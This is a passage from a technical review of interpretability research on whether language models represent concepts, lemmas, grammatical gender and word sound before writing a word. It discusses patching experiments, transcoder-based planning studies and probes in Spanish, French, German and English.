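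In other results, the language does come after the content. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that multilingual models recall facts through an English-centred mechanism and convert the answer to the target language in late layers. Qian and Scherrer found that in Gemma 3 4B, the choice of a specific non-English language also came several layers after the content.

That last stage is the least well-supported part of their account. Copying a state from a prompt for Swedish output into one for Norwegian Nynorsk produced Swedish in at most 12% of cases, and the figure for Russian and Ukrainian was 8%. When the source prompt was for English output, 68 to 94% of outputs switched to English. Qian and Scherrer point out that their method tests only one position at a time, so a weak effect may mean the information is elsewhere in the prompt.

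A model doesn't seem to settle the output language in one step at a fixed depth. A signal for Italian rather than Chinese can be present early, while the choice between Swedish and Norwegian may remain open much longer. The order of the stages before a word also depends on the task and the architecture, so one translation experiment can't establish a general order.

### Shared concepts early in training

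A model could start with separate concepts for each language and merge them later, or it could share concepts across languages almost from the start. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Meanings Meet* using 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. The first was saved after about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens.

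Their method was a stricter version of the averaging test. Suppose the target prompt asks for the English translation of the French *triomphe*, and the copied concept is CURTAIN. The researchers would average the states for "curtain" over 42 language pairs, such as Finnish to Polish, none of which involved French or English. The patched model should then write *curtain*. They tested 256 pairs of nouns, including many that are harder to picture than a book or a lemon. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, whereas earlier work had looked only at the first token, which can't always distinguish *organ* from *organizer*.

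For most language pairs, patching produced the intended word at least as accurately as ordinary translation, even early in training. For comparison, Körner and colleagues copied states from prompts that repeated an English word. At first, these English states worked best when the output was English, but for Russian and Chinese they were no better than the multilingual average. There was little sign that the model built concepts for English alone and shared them with other languages only later. The multilingual average also worked in OLMo 2 7B, whose training text is almost all English. It worked less well than English states there, but improved during training.

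Körner and colleagues doubt, however, that better scores after patching always mean better translation. Native speakers reviewed the outputs and found that patching often changed which meaning of an ambiguous word the model chose. The French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model translated it as *avocado* without patching and as *attorney*, the listed answer, with patching. Most languages have different words for lawyers and avocados, so averaging across languages removes the ambiguity. Patching also made the model less likely to copy words that exist in both languages. The patched model correctly translated the French *tour* as *tower*, whereas the unpatched model repeated *tour*.

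This offers another explanation for why averaging helped in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues. The average may be easier to translate because it has lost the peculiarities of each word, not because the model works better with a representation that has no language. The model couldn't translate the average if its representations of the languages had nothing in common, so the result is still evidence for a shared concept. But the gain in accuracy adds little to that evidence.

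Patching doesn't fully replace the original concept. When the copied state came from a prompt with the same two languages as the target, accuracy was no better than in ordinary translation, and often lower. There should have been no loss if the new state had completely overwritten the old one, so Körner and colleagues conclude that some information from the original word remains in the target run.

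### Why a shared concept is not a lemma

These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent the concept BOOK without representing *Buch* or *libro*. In the two-stage theory, this concept comes before the lemma. A bilingual speaker who wants to talk about a book also has a concept shared by both languages, and still has to select a word in one of them.

In most accounts of bilingual speech, each lemma belongs to a single language. In *Cognate Costs in Bilingual Speech Production*, Broersma, Carter and Acheson (2016) give the example of English *balloon* and Welsh *balŵn*, which have the same meaning and sound the same. On the view they describe as common, a bilingual who sees a balloon still activates two lemmas. In their experiment, 48 Welsh–English bilinguals named pictures in both languages and were slower to name a picture if the previous one had a matching pair of names like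 this. The researchers attribute the delay to competition between the two lemmas, although the delay measures that competition only indirectly.

Purmohammad (2015), in *Grammatical Encoding in Bilingual Language Production*, describes a model in which each lemma links to one concept and one language, but words from both languages share the nodes for grammar. The English *red* and its Persian equivalent *qermez* have separate lemmas that connect to the same "adjective" node. Other nodes specify whether an adjective goes before or after the noun, and speakers can use either order with words from both languages. This would explain why Persian–English bilinguals sometimes put an English adjective after its noun, as in Persian. In this model, grammar shared between languages isn't evidence of a shared lemma. If a patch carried "feminine" from Spanish into French, the language model might only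 be using one gender feature for both.

Psychologists also disagree about how much of a concept two languages share. *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* contrasts a model in which two languages have the same concepts but separate words with one in which translations share only some of their senses. *Language Mediated Concept Activation in Bilingual Memory Facilitates Cognitive Flexibility* assumes that a word and its translation have overlapping but not identical concepts. The nouns in the patching experiments may hide such differences, because concepts of concrete objects like books and lemons vary little between languages.

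The averaged state for BOOK can't be a lemma, because a lemma carries the grammar of a particular word and the averaged words differ in grammar. Gender shows this most clearly. The German *Buch* and Dutch *boek* are neuter, the Spanish *libro* is masculine, the Russian *kniga* is feminine, and the Chinese word has no gender. The average therefore can't have a single gender, yet the model translated it well.

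But the experiment would have given the same result if the original states had contained lemmas. Suppose that each state has a third part, which belongs to the particular word:

$$h_i = z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{lang}_i} + z_{\text{word}_i}$$

For *Buch*, the third part might include the neuter gender. Averaging weakens both the gender and the language but keeps the concept. The test therefore shows that the concept is enough for translation, but the model may still represent something more specific. The *avocat* example suggests that states from a single language do contain more than the concept, since the ambiguity between a lawyer and an avocado comes from the French word.

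The averaged states also came from words that the model was reading. The quotation mark in the first experiment is a more relevant place to look for a lemma, because the model was about to write there. From about layer 17, the state at that position led the model to write *libro*. That state might have contained a lemma for *libro*, the first token of its spelling, or only BOOK with an instruction to write Italian. If a language has one usual word for a concept, all three lead to the same output.

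### Synonyms and the missing test

Synonyms can help distinguish these possibilities, because a concept and a language together don't determine which synonym the model will write. French has *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce* for a shop, and a lemma would specify one of them. Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the acceptable words. That suited their purpose, but a state that specified *boutique* would get the same score as one that left all three open.

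Körner and colleagues recorded synonyms separately, such as when a patched model wrote *foreigner* where the list had *outlander*. The model was more likely to write the listed word if that word was common. Some outputs differed from the expected word in only one grammatical feature, such as *foreigners* for *foreigner*. These made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has many more inflected forms than English. The copied states came from other languages and couldn't have contained an English lemma, so the model must have chosen the English word after the patch. When it wrote *foreigners*, it may have chosen the word first and then the wrong ending, or it may have chosen both at once.

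*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) tested a set of English synonyms. In a sentence about a reporter who filed an article, people had suggested *story*, *piece*, *report* and *item* as replacements for *article*. The experiment strengthened one sense of *article* inside the model and measured whether these replacements became more likely as a group. This is a good test of control over a meaning, but not over a lemma, which should favour one word over the others.

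The closest evidence comes from disabling part of a model's ability to copy. Feucht and colleagues distinguish token heads, which copy text one token at a time, from concept heads, which attend to the end of a word and copy the whole word. When they disabled 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" into "many times". After the same change, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

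We would expect the model to keep the words, perhaps with some wrong forms, if the concept heads carried lemmas, and to replace many words with synonyms if they carried only concepts. In this sentence, the model mainly changed the small grammatical words and the word order, and kept unusual words such as *opalescent*, which fits neither prediction neatly. It may have kept the unusual words because they have few good synonyms, or because other token heads still worked. One sentence is also too little evidence to decide the question.

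Feucht and colleagues found the concept heads by testing which heads helped a model continue a word made of several tokens, such as *waxwing*. Copying such a head's output just before the word made the word's second token more likely. The first token, *w*, was already in the text when the model predicted the second, so the head could have supplied only a concept of the bird, rather than the English word, and the model would still have had enough to predict the rest.

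Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, later used the same two kinds of heads to separate meaning from spelling in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. They used the concept heads' weights to extract one part of each state, then did arithmetic on it, such as subtracting *Greece* from *Athens* and adding *China* to get *Beijing*. This gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the full states. The token heads' weights extracted another part, in which subtracting *code* from *coding* and adding *dance* gave *dancing*. The experiment didn't look for a third part, between meaning and surface form, that held a word and its grammar.

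None of these patching results shows that the model represents a word of a particular language before choosing the word's form. An experiment could test for this with the English synonyms *child* and *kid*, by copying a state from a run where the model is about to write *kid* into a run where it is about to write *children*. If the state encodes only the concept, and the target run still favors *child* over *kid*, the output should remain *children*. If the state encodes the finished form, the output should be *kid*. If it encodes the word but not its number, the output should be *kids*, which neither run was about to produce.

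All four forms would have to be single tokens. If the model wrote *kids* as *kid* and then *s*, it could choose the plural ending one step after the patch, and the result would not be evidence about the copied state. The experiment would also need several pairs of synonyms, because *kid* is more informal than *child*, and a state that carried only an informal tone could also produce *kids*.

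## Grammatical gender in language models

An experiment with *child* and *kid* has to use English nouns, whose grammar is almost entirely determined by their meaning. Nouns in Spanish, French and German have gender, and a model writing in these languages usually has to mark it before it writes the noun. In Spanish, for example, the model must choose *la* over *el* before it writes *luna* ("moon"), although nothing about the moon is feminine.

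Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, tested whether the words around a noun can predict its gender. Kann trained word vectors on Wikipedia in nine languages with word2vec, a method that treats each word as a single unit and learns only from the words around it. In one condition, a program first converted all the text to dictionary forms. This turned *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key") into *el llave bonito*, which no longer shows that *llave* is feminine.

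Kann extracted a scale from word vectors trained on ordinary text that correlated with the gender of inanimate nouns at about 0.85 in both Spanish and French. With vectors trained on text without agreement, the correlation fell to about 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. The information about a noun's gender in the surrounding words therefore comes almost entirely from the words that agree with it.

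A hidden state that contains only a concept can't determine which gender of article to write. Gender is therefore the clearest available test of whether a model represents a particular word before writing it. The position just before the article also resembles a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people often know the gender of a noun they can't say.

### Endings and other shortcuts

Spanish endings indicate gender as reliably as Italian ones, so a probe can often identify a noun's gender from its spelling. If 90 of 100 test nouns are masculine in *-o* or feminine in *-a* and the other ten break this pattern, a probe that detects only the last letter will score 90%. That score looks like good evidence that the model represents gender, but the probe will misclassify all ten exceptions, for example by labeling *mano* ("hand", feminine) as masculine and *mapa* ("map", masculine) as feminine.

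The same problem affects the words a model is about to write. If a model has already chosen the spelling *manzana* ("apple"), it could choose *la* because of the final *-a*. The output would still be *la manzana*, even though the model had chosen the noun's form before its gender, the reverse of the order in the two-stage theory. The correct article is more informative before a noun like *mano* ("hand"), which is feminine but ends in *-o*.

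A model can also get the article right without settling on any noun. The probability of *la* only has to match the combined probability of the feminine nouns that might follow:

$$P(\textit{la} \mid \text{text}) \approx \sum_{n\ \text{feminine}} P(n \mid \text{text})$$

This assumes that the article comes directly before the noun. If the noun must be a fruit and the model gives *manzana* 40%, *pera* ("pear", feminine) 30% and *melón* ("melon", masculine) 30%, then *la* should get 70%, although no noun has a majority. A model could learn to estimate this total directly from the kind of text that precedes *la*.

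Agreement between an article and its noun doesn't show which one the model chose first. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) examined translations into Italian, Spanish and French, and found that the article matched the gender of the profession noun after it in 97.4 to 100% of cases. But many profession nouns have both a masculine and a feminine form, such as the Spanish *enfermero* and *enfermera* (nurse). A model could choose *la* first, perhaps because of a stereotype, and then write *enfermera* to match. Most nouns for objects have only one gender, so they are better for testing whether the noun determines the article.

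### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this problem directly, as part of a broader investigation of whether language models plan what they write. Their definition of planning has two conditions, and both require a representation of a later word to have an effect:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later, beyond the very next token.
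- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for the word.

A model that reads *The capital of Texas* may already represent *Austin*. If removing that representation stops the model from writing *Austin* later, the model was planning forward. But the next word, *is*, would be the same whatever the capital was called, so the model was not planning backward. If a representation of the Spanish noun *manzana* ("apple") makes a model write *la* before it, the model is planning backward, because the article depends on the noun's gender.

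Hanna and Ameisen don't accept a successful probe as evidence of planning. For example, a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but no plan. They tested this on stories in which a model had to introduce an animal. A probe could predict the animal fairly well in some models from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced those states with states from another prompt, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal.

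To find representations that do have an effect, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one feed-forward network of a language model, but does so through a large set of features, few of which are active at once:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the input to the feed-forward network, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\tilde{h}'$ approximates the network's output. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each transcoder for Qwen-3, the model family in this study, has 163,840 features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose scores it raises.

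The next step is to build a circuit, a map of which features affect which others on a particular input. The method holds the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed, so the remaining effects simply add up. If we ignore routes through attention and a constant factor, the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$\text{effect}_{s \to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $d_s$ is the vector that $s$ adds to the hidden state and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ responds to. The map also includes whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, as separate error terms with no interpretation. A circuit can therefore be incomplete, and this matters for the Spanish results.

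### *An accountant* and *1 dog*

Hanna and Ameisen built circuits for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested a sixth, with 32 billion parameters, but examined only its output. In all three tasks, the model has to write a short function word that depends on the word after it.

| Task | Example | Test items | Result for the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a/an* | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | 458 (353 *a*, 105 *an*) | Recall of *an* passes 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters |
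| *is/are* | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | 360 | Recall of *is* is perfect from 8 billion parameters |
| *el/la* | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es **el** pulpo | 411 (223 *el*, 188 *la*) | Recall of *la* never exceeds 0.6 |

Recall is how often a model writes a form when that form is needed. In the first task, every model's recall of *a* was above 0.8. Recall of *an* was zero for the two smallest models, which always wrote *a*, and improved steadily in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

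In the largest model's circuit for the accountant example, features for *accountant* are active at the word *is*, before the article. They activate features that promote saying *a* or *an*, and these raise the score of *an*. The *accountant* features appear to be the ordinary features for the word, not special planning features.

To test these features systematically, Hanna and Ameisen needed an automatic rule for picking them out. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at *is* and either raised the score of the expected noun (or its first piece) or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They then made two changes:

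- Where a model had written the right article, they set its planning features to zero. This made *an* less likely where it was correct.
- Where a model had written the wrong article, they multiplied the planning features by five. This made *an* much more likely where it was correct, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Neither change had much effect where *a* was correct, presumably because *a* is the default and doesn't depend on a particular noun. Boosting randomly chosen active features didn't help. The two mid-sized models had far fewer planning features active when they failed to write *an* than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not to activate it reliably.

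A simpler explanation is that the *accountant* feature happens to point partly towards the token *an*, and so raises its score without any intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, so only direct effects could reach the output. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them made things worse as often as better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those for saying *a* or *an*. This result is the kind of evidence that the test of use requires.

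A model might also have learned *an accountant* as a single chunk, with the article as just the start of a longer word. Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely because they also found planning in *there is 1 dog left*, which is much less plausible as a chunk. That shows planning doesn't always depend on chunks, but it doesn't rule them out for *an accountant*. In another experiment, boosting the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories often made a model write the planned noun, but seldom with *a* or *an* before it. This is some evidence against a chunk, because boosting a chunk should have produced the article too.

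The same person can be *a lawyer* or *an attorney*, so the concept alone doesn't determine the article. Choosing the article requires information about the particular word, which Qwen-3 14B evidently has one step before producing that word. But the choice between *a* and *an* depends on how the next word sounds, and in the two-stage theory sound belongs to the form, not the lemma.

The choice between *is* and *are* is grammatical, but here it depends on meaning, because one dog takes *is* and four dogs take *are*. The small models could do the arithmetic, since they still wrote the right number after the wrong verb, as in *there are 1 dog*, but they did not use the number to choose the verb. So of the three tasks, only the Spanish one tests grammar that belongs to a particular word.

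### Why *la* is harder

The Spanish items have the same format as those for *a/an*, but the results are much weaker. Recall of *el* was generally high at every model size. Recall of *la* improved with size but never passed 0.6. Even so, the better models have some information about the noun's gender. A model with no such information that wrote *la* for 60% of feminine nouns would also write it for 60% of masculine ones, so its recall of *el* would be only 40%.

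This information doesn't seem to come from planning features. Hanna and Ameisen found far fewer of them than in the English task, and removing or boosting them hardly changed which article the model chose. The features they did find responded to the English translation of the planned word. Before *el pulpo*, for example, such a feature would respond to *octopus*, which has no grammatical gender.

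The model may get some articles right by copying them from the definitions. The example in the table begins with *El animal marino* ("the marine animal"), so a model that copied the first article would get *el pulpo* right without representing an octopus. Copying would fail for an animal with a feminine name, such as *la ballena* ("the whale"). Hanna and Ameisen don't report how often the definition's article matches the answer's.

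There are two plausible explanations for the weak results. The first is that the model plans a concept, and the concept has no gender. This fits the English features well, because a feature that responds to *octopus* may represent the concept OCTOPUS rather than the English word, as with the English words in the logit lens. If so, the model would write *el* by default or from other cues, and determine the noun's gender only later or not at all.

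Hanna and Ameisen favour the second explanation, that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish. It is strongest in English and Chinese, and with more training in Spanish it might activate planning features as reliably as it does before *an accountant*.

They ran a small test in Chinese, which has no gender but requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like *loaf* in *a loaf of bread*. Horses take one measure word and cows another. In ten sentences, they replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. This produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. So Qwen-3 can plan backward in a language other than English, at least one it handles well. But measure words often depend on meaning. Long, thin things share one, for example. A concept alone could be enough to determine many of them, so the Chinese result is compatible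 with both explanations.

*Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to choose Spanish determiners for English nouns. For inanimate nouns, the model's choice matched the gender of the Spanish translation 96% of the time when the translation was masculine and 80% when it was feminine. Human participants matched it 89% and 62% of the time. A model can therefore find the Spanish gender from an English noun if it has good enough access to the Spanish word. This slightly favours the second explanation, although GPT-4o-mini was given the noun, while Qwen-3 had to find it from a definition.

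The explanations also overlap. To get from OCTOPUS to *el*, a model has to reach *pulpo* or at least its gender, and weakness in Spanish may well consist of poor links from good concepts to Spanish words. Another possibility is that Qwen-3 does represent *pulpo* but the transcoders fail to capture it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this may have happened with the larger numbers in the *is/are* task.

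The Spanish result shows that the features found so far behave more like concepts than like Spanish nouns, but it isn't evidence that language models have no lemmas. A stronger test would test a model fluent in Spanish on two synonyms of different genders, such as *el ordenador* and *la computadora* (both "the computer"). Boosting a feature for the concept should make both articles more likely, or neither, whereas boosting a lemma for *computadora* should favour *la*.

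### Gender features shared across languages

Models handle gender much better once the noun is in the text. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that the German pronouns *er* and *sie* and their other traditional forms agreed almost perfectly with the noun's gender, with or without an introductory sentence. A model could produce this agreement by storing gender once for each noun and using it for articles, adjectives and pronouns. It could instead store many separate pairings, such as *la* with *manzana* and *roja* ("red") with *manzana*, and never represent "feminine" as such.

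In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of gender, number, tense and other grammatical properties in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down a hidden state rather than the output of a feed-forward network. For each property and language, they trained a probe on layer 16 and identified the 32 features that influenced the probe most.

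Up to half of these features were shared across languages. One was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the tested languages that have grammatical gender. Across the grammatical properties tested in Llama 3, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it almost as much, to 64%.

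These results are good evidence for an abstract category, because a feature that responds to gender in many languages can't be tied to one language's words, such as *la* or *die*. They are much weaker evidence that a model represents gender as a property of individual nouns. Brinkmann and colleagues summed the hidden states of each sentence before giving them to the probe, so the method doesn't link gender to a particular word. Sentences with a masculine pronoun and sentences with a masculine noun could therefore produce similar inputs to the probe. Masculine gender also shared about 41% of its features with singular number, compared with an average of 14% across pairs of properties, perhaps because words like the French *il* ("he") express both.

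A shared feature for "masculine" couldn't be a lemma, because something else has to link it to *nuage* and not to *Wolke*. It is more like one of the shared grammar nodes in the bilingual model that Purmohammad describes. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't look for links from individual words to such features.

They also tested whether the features affect a model's output. While Llama 3 translated short sentences among English, French and German, they fixed a single gender feature at an unusually high or low value. This often changed the gender in the translation, such as from a masculine to a feminine pronoun, and rarely changed number or tense. But a pronoun for a person usually depends on the person's gender, so this tests gender as part of the meaning more than the grammatical gender of a noun like *luna*. They also found that some features that strongly influenced the probe had little effect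 on the model's output.

### A direction from masculine to feminine

Gender might also appear as a single direction in the vector space, with masculine nouns towards one end and feminine nouns towards the other. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for such a direction in BERT-style encoders, using almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. They placed every noun in short, neutral sentences, took its vector from the last layer, and compared several ways of finding the direction. The simplest worked best, which was to subtract the average feminine vector from the average masculine one:

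$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{w \in M} e_w - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{w \in F} e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the vector of noun $w$, and $M$ and $F$ are the sets of masculine and feminine nouns. To evaluate a direction, Xiao and Li removed it from the vectors of nouns that they hadn't used to calculate it, and measured how far this closed the gap between the genders. The average reduction was 93% for the difference of averages, and 77% and 44% for two methods that search for the best boundary between the groups.

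The measure itself is hard to interpret. One passage says that they measured the remaining gap along the direction they had just removed. If $d$ has length 1, the remaining gap along it must be zero, because

$$\big(e_w - (e_w \cdot d)\,d\big)\cdot d = e_w \cdot d - e_w \cdot d = 0$$

and every method would have scored 100%. Another passage says that they measured the gap along a separate direction for male and female meaning, which is consistent with scores below 100%. In that case, the 93% shows that removing $d$ also removes most of the difference in that other direction, and not necessarily most of the information about gender.

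Spelling is a more basic difficulty, because the difference of averages $d$ reflects any difference between the two groups of nouns, not only gender. Suppose 80% of the masculine nouns end in *-o* but only 5% of the feminine ones do, and that this ending adds a vector $z_o$ to a noun's state. Then $d$ contains $0.75\,z_o$, even if the model doesn't represent gender separately.

Articles cause the same problem. Xiao and Li adjusted the determiners in their sentences to fit each noun, so a masculine noun might follow *el* and a feminine one *la*, and an encoder can add that information to the noun's vector. A direction that looks like the noun's gender may therefore partly encode which article precedes the noun. The result is compatible with both an abstract property and stored pairs. Sentences without gendered words, along with nouns like *mano* and *mapa*, would be a better test.

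### German articles: a rule or a list?

German gives a clearer contrast between the two possibilities because its definite articles depend on both gender and case (the noun's grammatical role in the sentence), and several articles are used for more than one combination of gender and case.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *der* | *den* | *dem* | *des* |
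| Neuter | *das* | *das* | *dem* | *des* |
| Feminine | *die* | *die* | *der* | *der* |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different article in a given cell of this table. They trained a small network to compress these changes into a single number and expand that number into a general update to the weights. In one case, the update was meant to replace *die* with *der* in the nominative, as if a feminine noun had become masculine. They explicitly trained for no change in any other combination of gender and case.

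If the model represents gender and case separately and applies a rule, the change should either stay where it was trained or affect the noun's gender in every case. If it affects every case, *der* should become less likely for a feminine noun in the dative, because the masculine dative is *dem*. But *der* became more likely there in five of the six models, so the update had apparently strengthened the word *der* itself and not just the masculine gender. The exception was LLaMA, the largest model tested (3.2 billion parameters), so larger models may rely less on such associations.

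Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changed most. Among updates that swapped the same two articles, such as *der* and *die*, in different genders or cases, the two most similar updates shared 75 to 90% of these weights, averaged over the models. In a control group of updates involving different articles, the figure was 39%.

They conclude that models rely at least partly on memorized associations to choose German articles, rather than on rules alone. The unexpected increase in *der* supports this better than the shared weights do, because even a model that worked out gender and case perfectly would have to write the same word *der*, and might well use the same weights for that last step.

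The effects were also small. Most article probabilities changed by less than one percentage point because Drechsel and colleagues used only updates that left the model's general performance almost intact. The program that labelled gender and case was correct in 82% of the examples they checked by hand, although they found no sign that these errors explain the pattern.

Most importantly for the lemma, the models in this study had the noun in their input. Encoders use the text on both sides of a missing article. Drechsel and colleagues added a component to the decoder-only models so that they could also use the text on both sides, because the text before an article often doesn't determine the noun. The study therefore tests how a model selects the form of an article when the noun is given. The results favour stored associations for that step, but a model could memorize articles in this way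 and still store each noun's gender once.

### Teaching a model a new noun

New nouns test more directly whether a model stores gender as a property of the noun or stores only pairs of words. After seeing *le* before a new French noun, a model that stores gender should be able to write *vert* ("green", masculine) and not *verte*. If it stores only word pairs, seeing *le* should not help it choose the adjective's form.

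Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, ran this experiment on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, both trained on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They created each new noun by averaging the vectors of two existing nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). Every word was a single token, so the new noun had no ending that could reveal its gender. The models then learned the noun from between one and ten sentences, such as *j'ai vu le* ("I saw the") followed by the noun, and only the word vectors could change.

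After five sentences, the transformer chose the right adjective or participle about 98% of the time for nouns it had seen with *le* and 89% for those it had seen with *la*. It also chose correctly between *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which") about 94% of the time when it had learned the gender from an adjective or a participle. The LSTM did at least as well and often needed only one sentence.

This is the best evidence here that gender behaves as an abstract property of a word. A single change to the word vectors affected forms that the model had never seen with the noun, which wouldn't happen if the model had only memorized article–noun pairs.

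But the model may still have learned the property through such pairs. The models used the same vector for a word as input and as output. When a model trains on a sentence with *le* before the noun, part of the change to the noun's vector is

$$\Delta w_{\text{noun}} = \eta\,(1-p)\,h_{\textit{le}}$$

where $h_{\textit{le}}$ is the final hidden state at *le*, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the noun, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This moves the noun towards the state that precedes masculine nouns, and so probably towards those nouns themselves. The rest of the network then treats it as one of them, including when it chooses an adjective. Because the new vector began halfway between a masculine and a feminine noun, a small step may have been enough.

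Sukumaran and colleagues are cautious for a related reason. Learning also changed the transformer's vector for *le* considerably, even when the sentences it learned from contained only *la* or no gendered article. They suggest that the transformer may group nouns, articles and adjectives that occur together, rather than treating the noun as the source of the gender. They compare this to young children, who seem to learn an article and its noun as one unit at first. A model could begin with such pairs and end up with a representation of gender that works for any kind of agreement.

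In all of these tests, the noun came before the word that had to agree with it, so the model was reading the noun, not preparing to write it. The experiment shows that a word's representation can include its gender, but not that the model retrieves the gender before writing the word, as it would need to do to choose *la* in *la luna*.

Sukumaran and colleagues also gave 25 native French speakers a similar task, with one example of each new noun. The speakers averaged above 75% when inferring an adjective or participle from an article, but their accuracy for feminine nouns was close to chance when choosing between *lequel* and *laquelle*. People have grammatical gender and still default to the masculine when a noun is unfamiliar, so Qwen-3's preference for *el* is not by itself evidence that it lacks an abstract gender.

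## Sound and spelling: when word form becomes available

To pass the test of order, a model must have the gender of an upcoming noun available at earlier layers than its sound or spelling. A text model produces no sound, but some of its choices depend on sound. English has *an hour* but *a university*, so neither the first letter nor the meaning of the next word is enough to choose the article.

Models often have this information one token before they write the word. That alone doesn't show two stages, because the sound may become available at the same moment as the word.

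### A direction that separates *a* from *an*

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between *a* and *an* in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. They started with the embeddings. From English Wikipedia, they collected tokens that followed *a* or *an* at least 30 times and followed the same one at least 95% of the time. They counted tokens that usually followed *an* as beginning with a vowel sound and the rest as beginning with a consonant sound.

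The first letter gives the right label for nearly all of these words. Kim and Lee therefore trained a linear classifier only on regular words such as *apple* and *banana*, and tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. A classifier that had learned only to detect vowel letters would get every exception wrong. Theirs classified all 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

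The classifier measures how far an embedding points along a single direction, $d$. Kim and Lee removed $d$ from all the embeddings and trained a new classifier. It did no better than chance, so they conclude that the embeddings encode the property in one dimension. But the new scores were oddly low. In Llama, the new classifier was right 41% of the time, whereas classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 61%. This gap suggests that removing $d$ also distorted the data, so the claim about a single dimension is less secure than the result on the exceptions.

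To find out whether the direction affects the choice of article, Kim and Lee invented new tokens. Each began as a random vector from a distribution that matched real embeddings. They removed whatever part of it lay along $d$, which left $\tilde{z}$, and then added back a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$z(\alpha) = \tilde{z} + \alpha d$$

Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented token, continuing from *I saw*. When $\alpha$ was set to the average for consonant-initial words, the models almost always chose *a*. When it was set to the average for vowel-initial words, they mostly chose *an*, though with a weaker preference. These tokens did not appear in training, so the models couldn't have memorized an article for them.

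This is good evidence that the models apply a general pattern and not just a list of words, but it is less clear that the pattern concerns sound. The labels came from the use of *a* and *an* in Wikipedia, so $d$ might represent only a word's tendency to follow *an*, which in English almost always coincides with an initial vowel sound. Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether invented nouns began with a vowel or consonant sound, and changing $\alpha$ had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. They interpret this as a gap between the information a model uses when it writes and the information it can report. But the result would be the same if $d$ represented only the choice of article.

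### Predicting the next word before the article

In the translation task, the invented noun was already in the prompt, but a model writing freely has to choose *a* or *an* before it writes the next word.

Kim and Lee looked for that word with the Future Lens, a method that Pal and colleagues introduced in 2023. Unlike the logit lens, it estimates the token after the next one. For each layer $\ell$, Kim and Lee trained a linear map

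$$F_\ell(h_t^{(\ell)}) = W_\ell h_t^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$$

Suppose the text is *I saw an apple*. The map converts the state at *saw* into an approximation of the final state at *an*. Applying the unembedding to the result should give *apple*.

In late layers, the right word was among the lens's top five tokens in about 90% of cases, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. But Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and, given the article, the next word. The 90% therefore applies to words that were easy to predict, such as *member* in the phrase *as a member of*, which appears in one example. Kim and Lee give no figure for unfiltered text.

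They filtered the random positions in the same way, so the filter doesn't explain the difference. The articles may explain some of it, because *a* adds so little to a sentence that a model can predict *member* almost as well before the article as after it. Predicting *particles* two tokens early is harder if the word in between is *atomic*.

Next, Kim and Lee tested whether the predicted word's sound affects the article. They ran the lens backwards to convert $d$ into a direction in the state before the article:

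$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d \rVert}$$

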